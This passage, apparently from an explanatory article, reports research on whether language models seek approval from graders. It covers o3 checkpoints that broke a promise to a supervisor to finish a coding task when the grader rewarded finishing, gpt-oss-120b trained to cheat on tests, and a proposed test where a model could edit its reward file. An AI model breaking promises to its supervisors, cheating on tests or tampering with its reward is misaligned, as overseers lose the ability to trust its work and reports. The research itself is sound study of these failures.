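They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's older model o3 saved partway through training, called checkpoints. The checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model must choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

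| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have kept the late checkpoint's rate high in both cases, but the rate fell to 9% when only the documents changed. A mistaken assumption that the grader's verdict reflects the leadership's wishes doesn't explain the result either, because the two conflict in the documents. Of the experiments here, this one gives the best evidence of a goal about the scoring itself.

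Similar tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed the same pattern more weakly. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints followed the grader's preference more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

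The rise during training is what we would expect from Christiano's argument, but it isn't the choice that Turner's definition describes. The model that broke its promise finished the task, and nobody offered it reward for leaving the task undone. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The model didn't always recall the invented facts in some of the coding environments, and the documents may have differed in ways that favoured one authority over another.

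Other evidence comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the representation influenced its behaviour, which researchers could not learn from watching an agent's behaviour alone.

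The method doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Documents in which the grader's scores no longer affect the model could help, because only the first kind of model would still have a reason to please the grader.

The test also includes cases where the grader's verdict conflicts with the developers' wishes, but none where it conflicts with the stored reward. Researchers could add invented documents saying that the reward comes from a file the model can edit, and give a second copy of the model documents saying that nobody reads that file. If only the first copy edited the file, it would be treating the file as its reward. If neither copy edited it but both still followed the grader, the model would be more like an agent that tapes a photograph over the lens than one that writes a 1 in the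 register.
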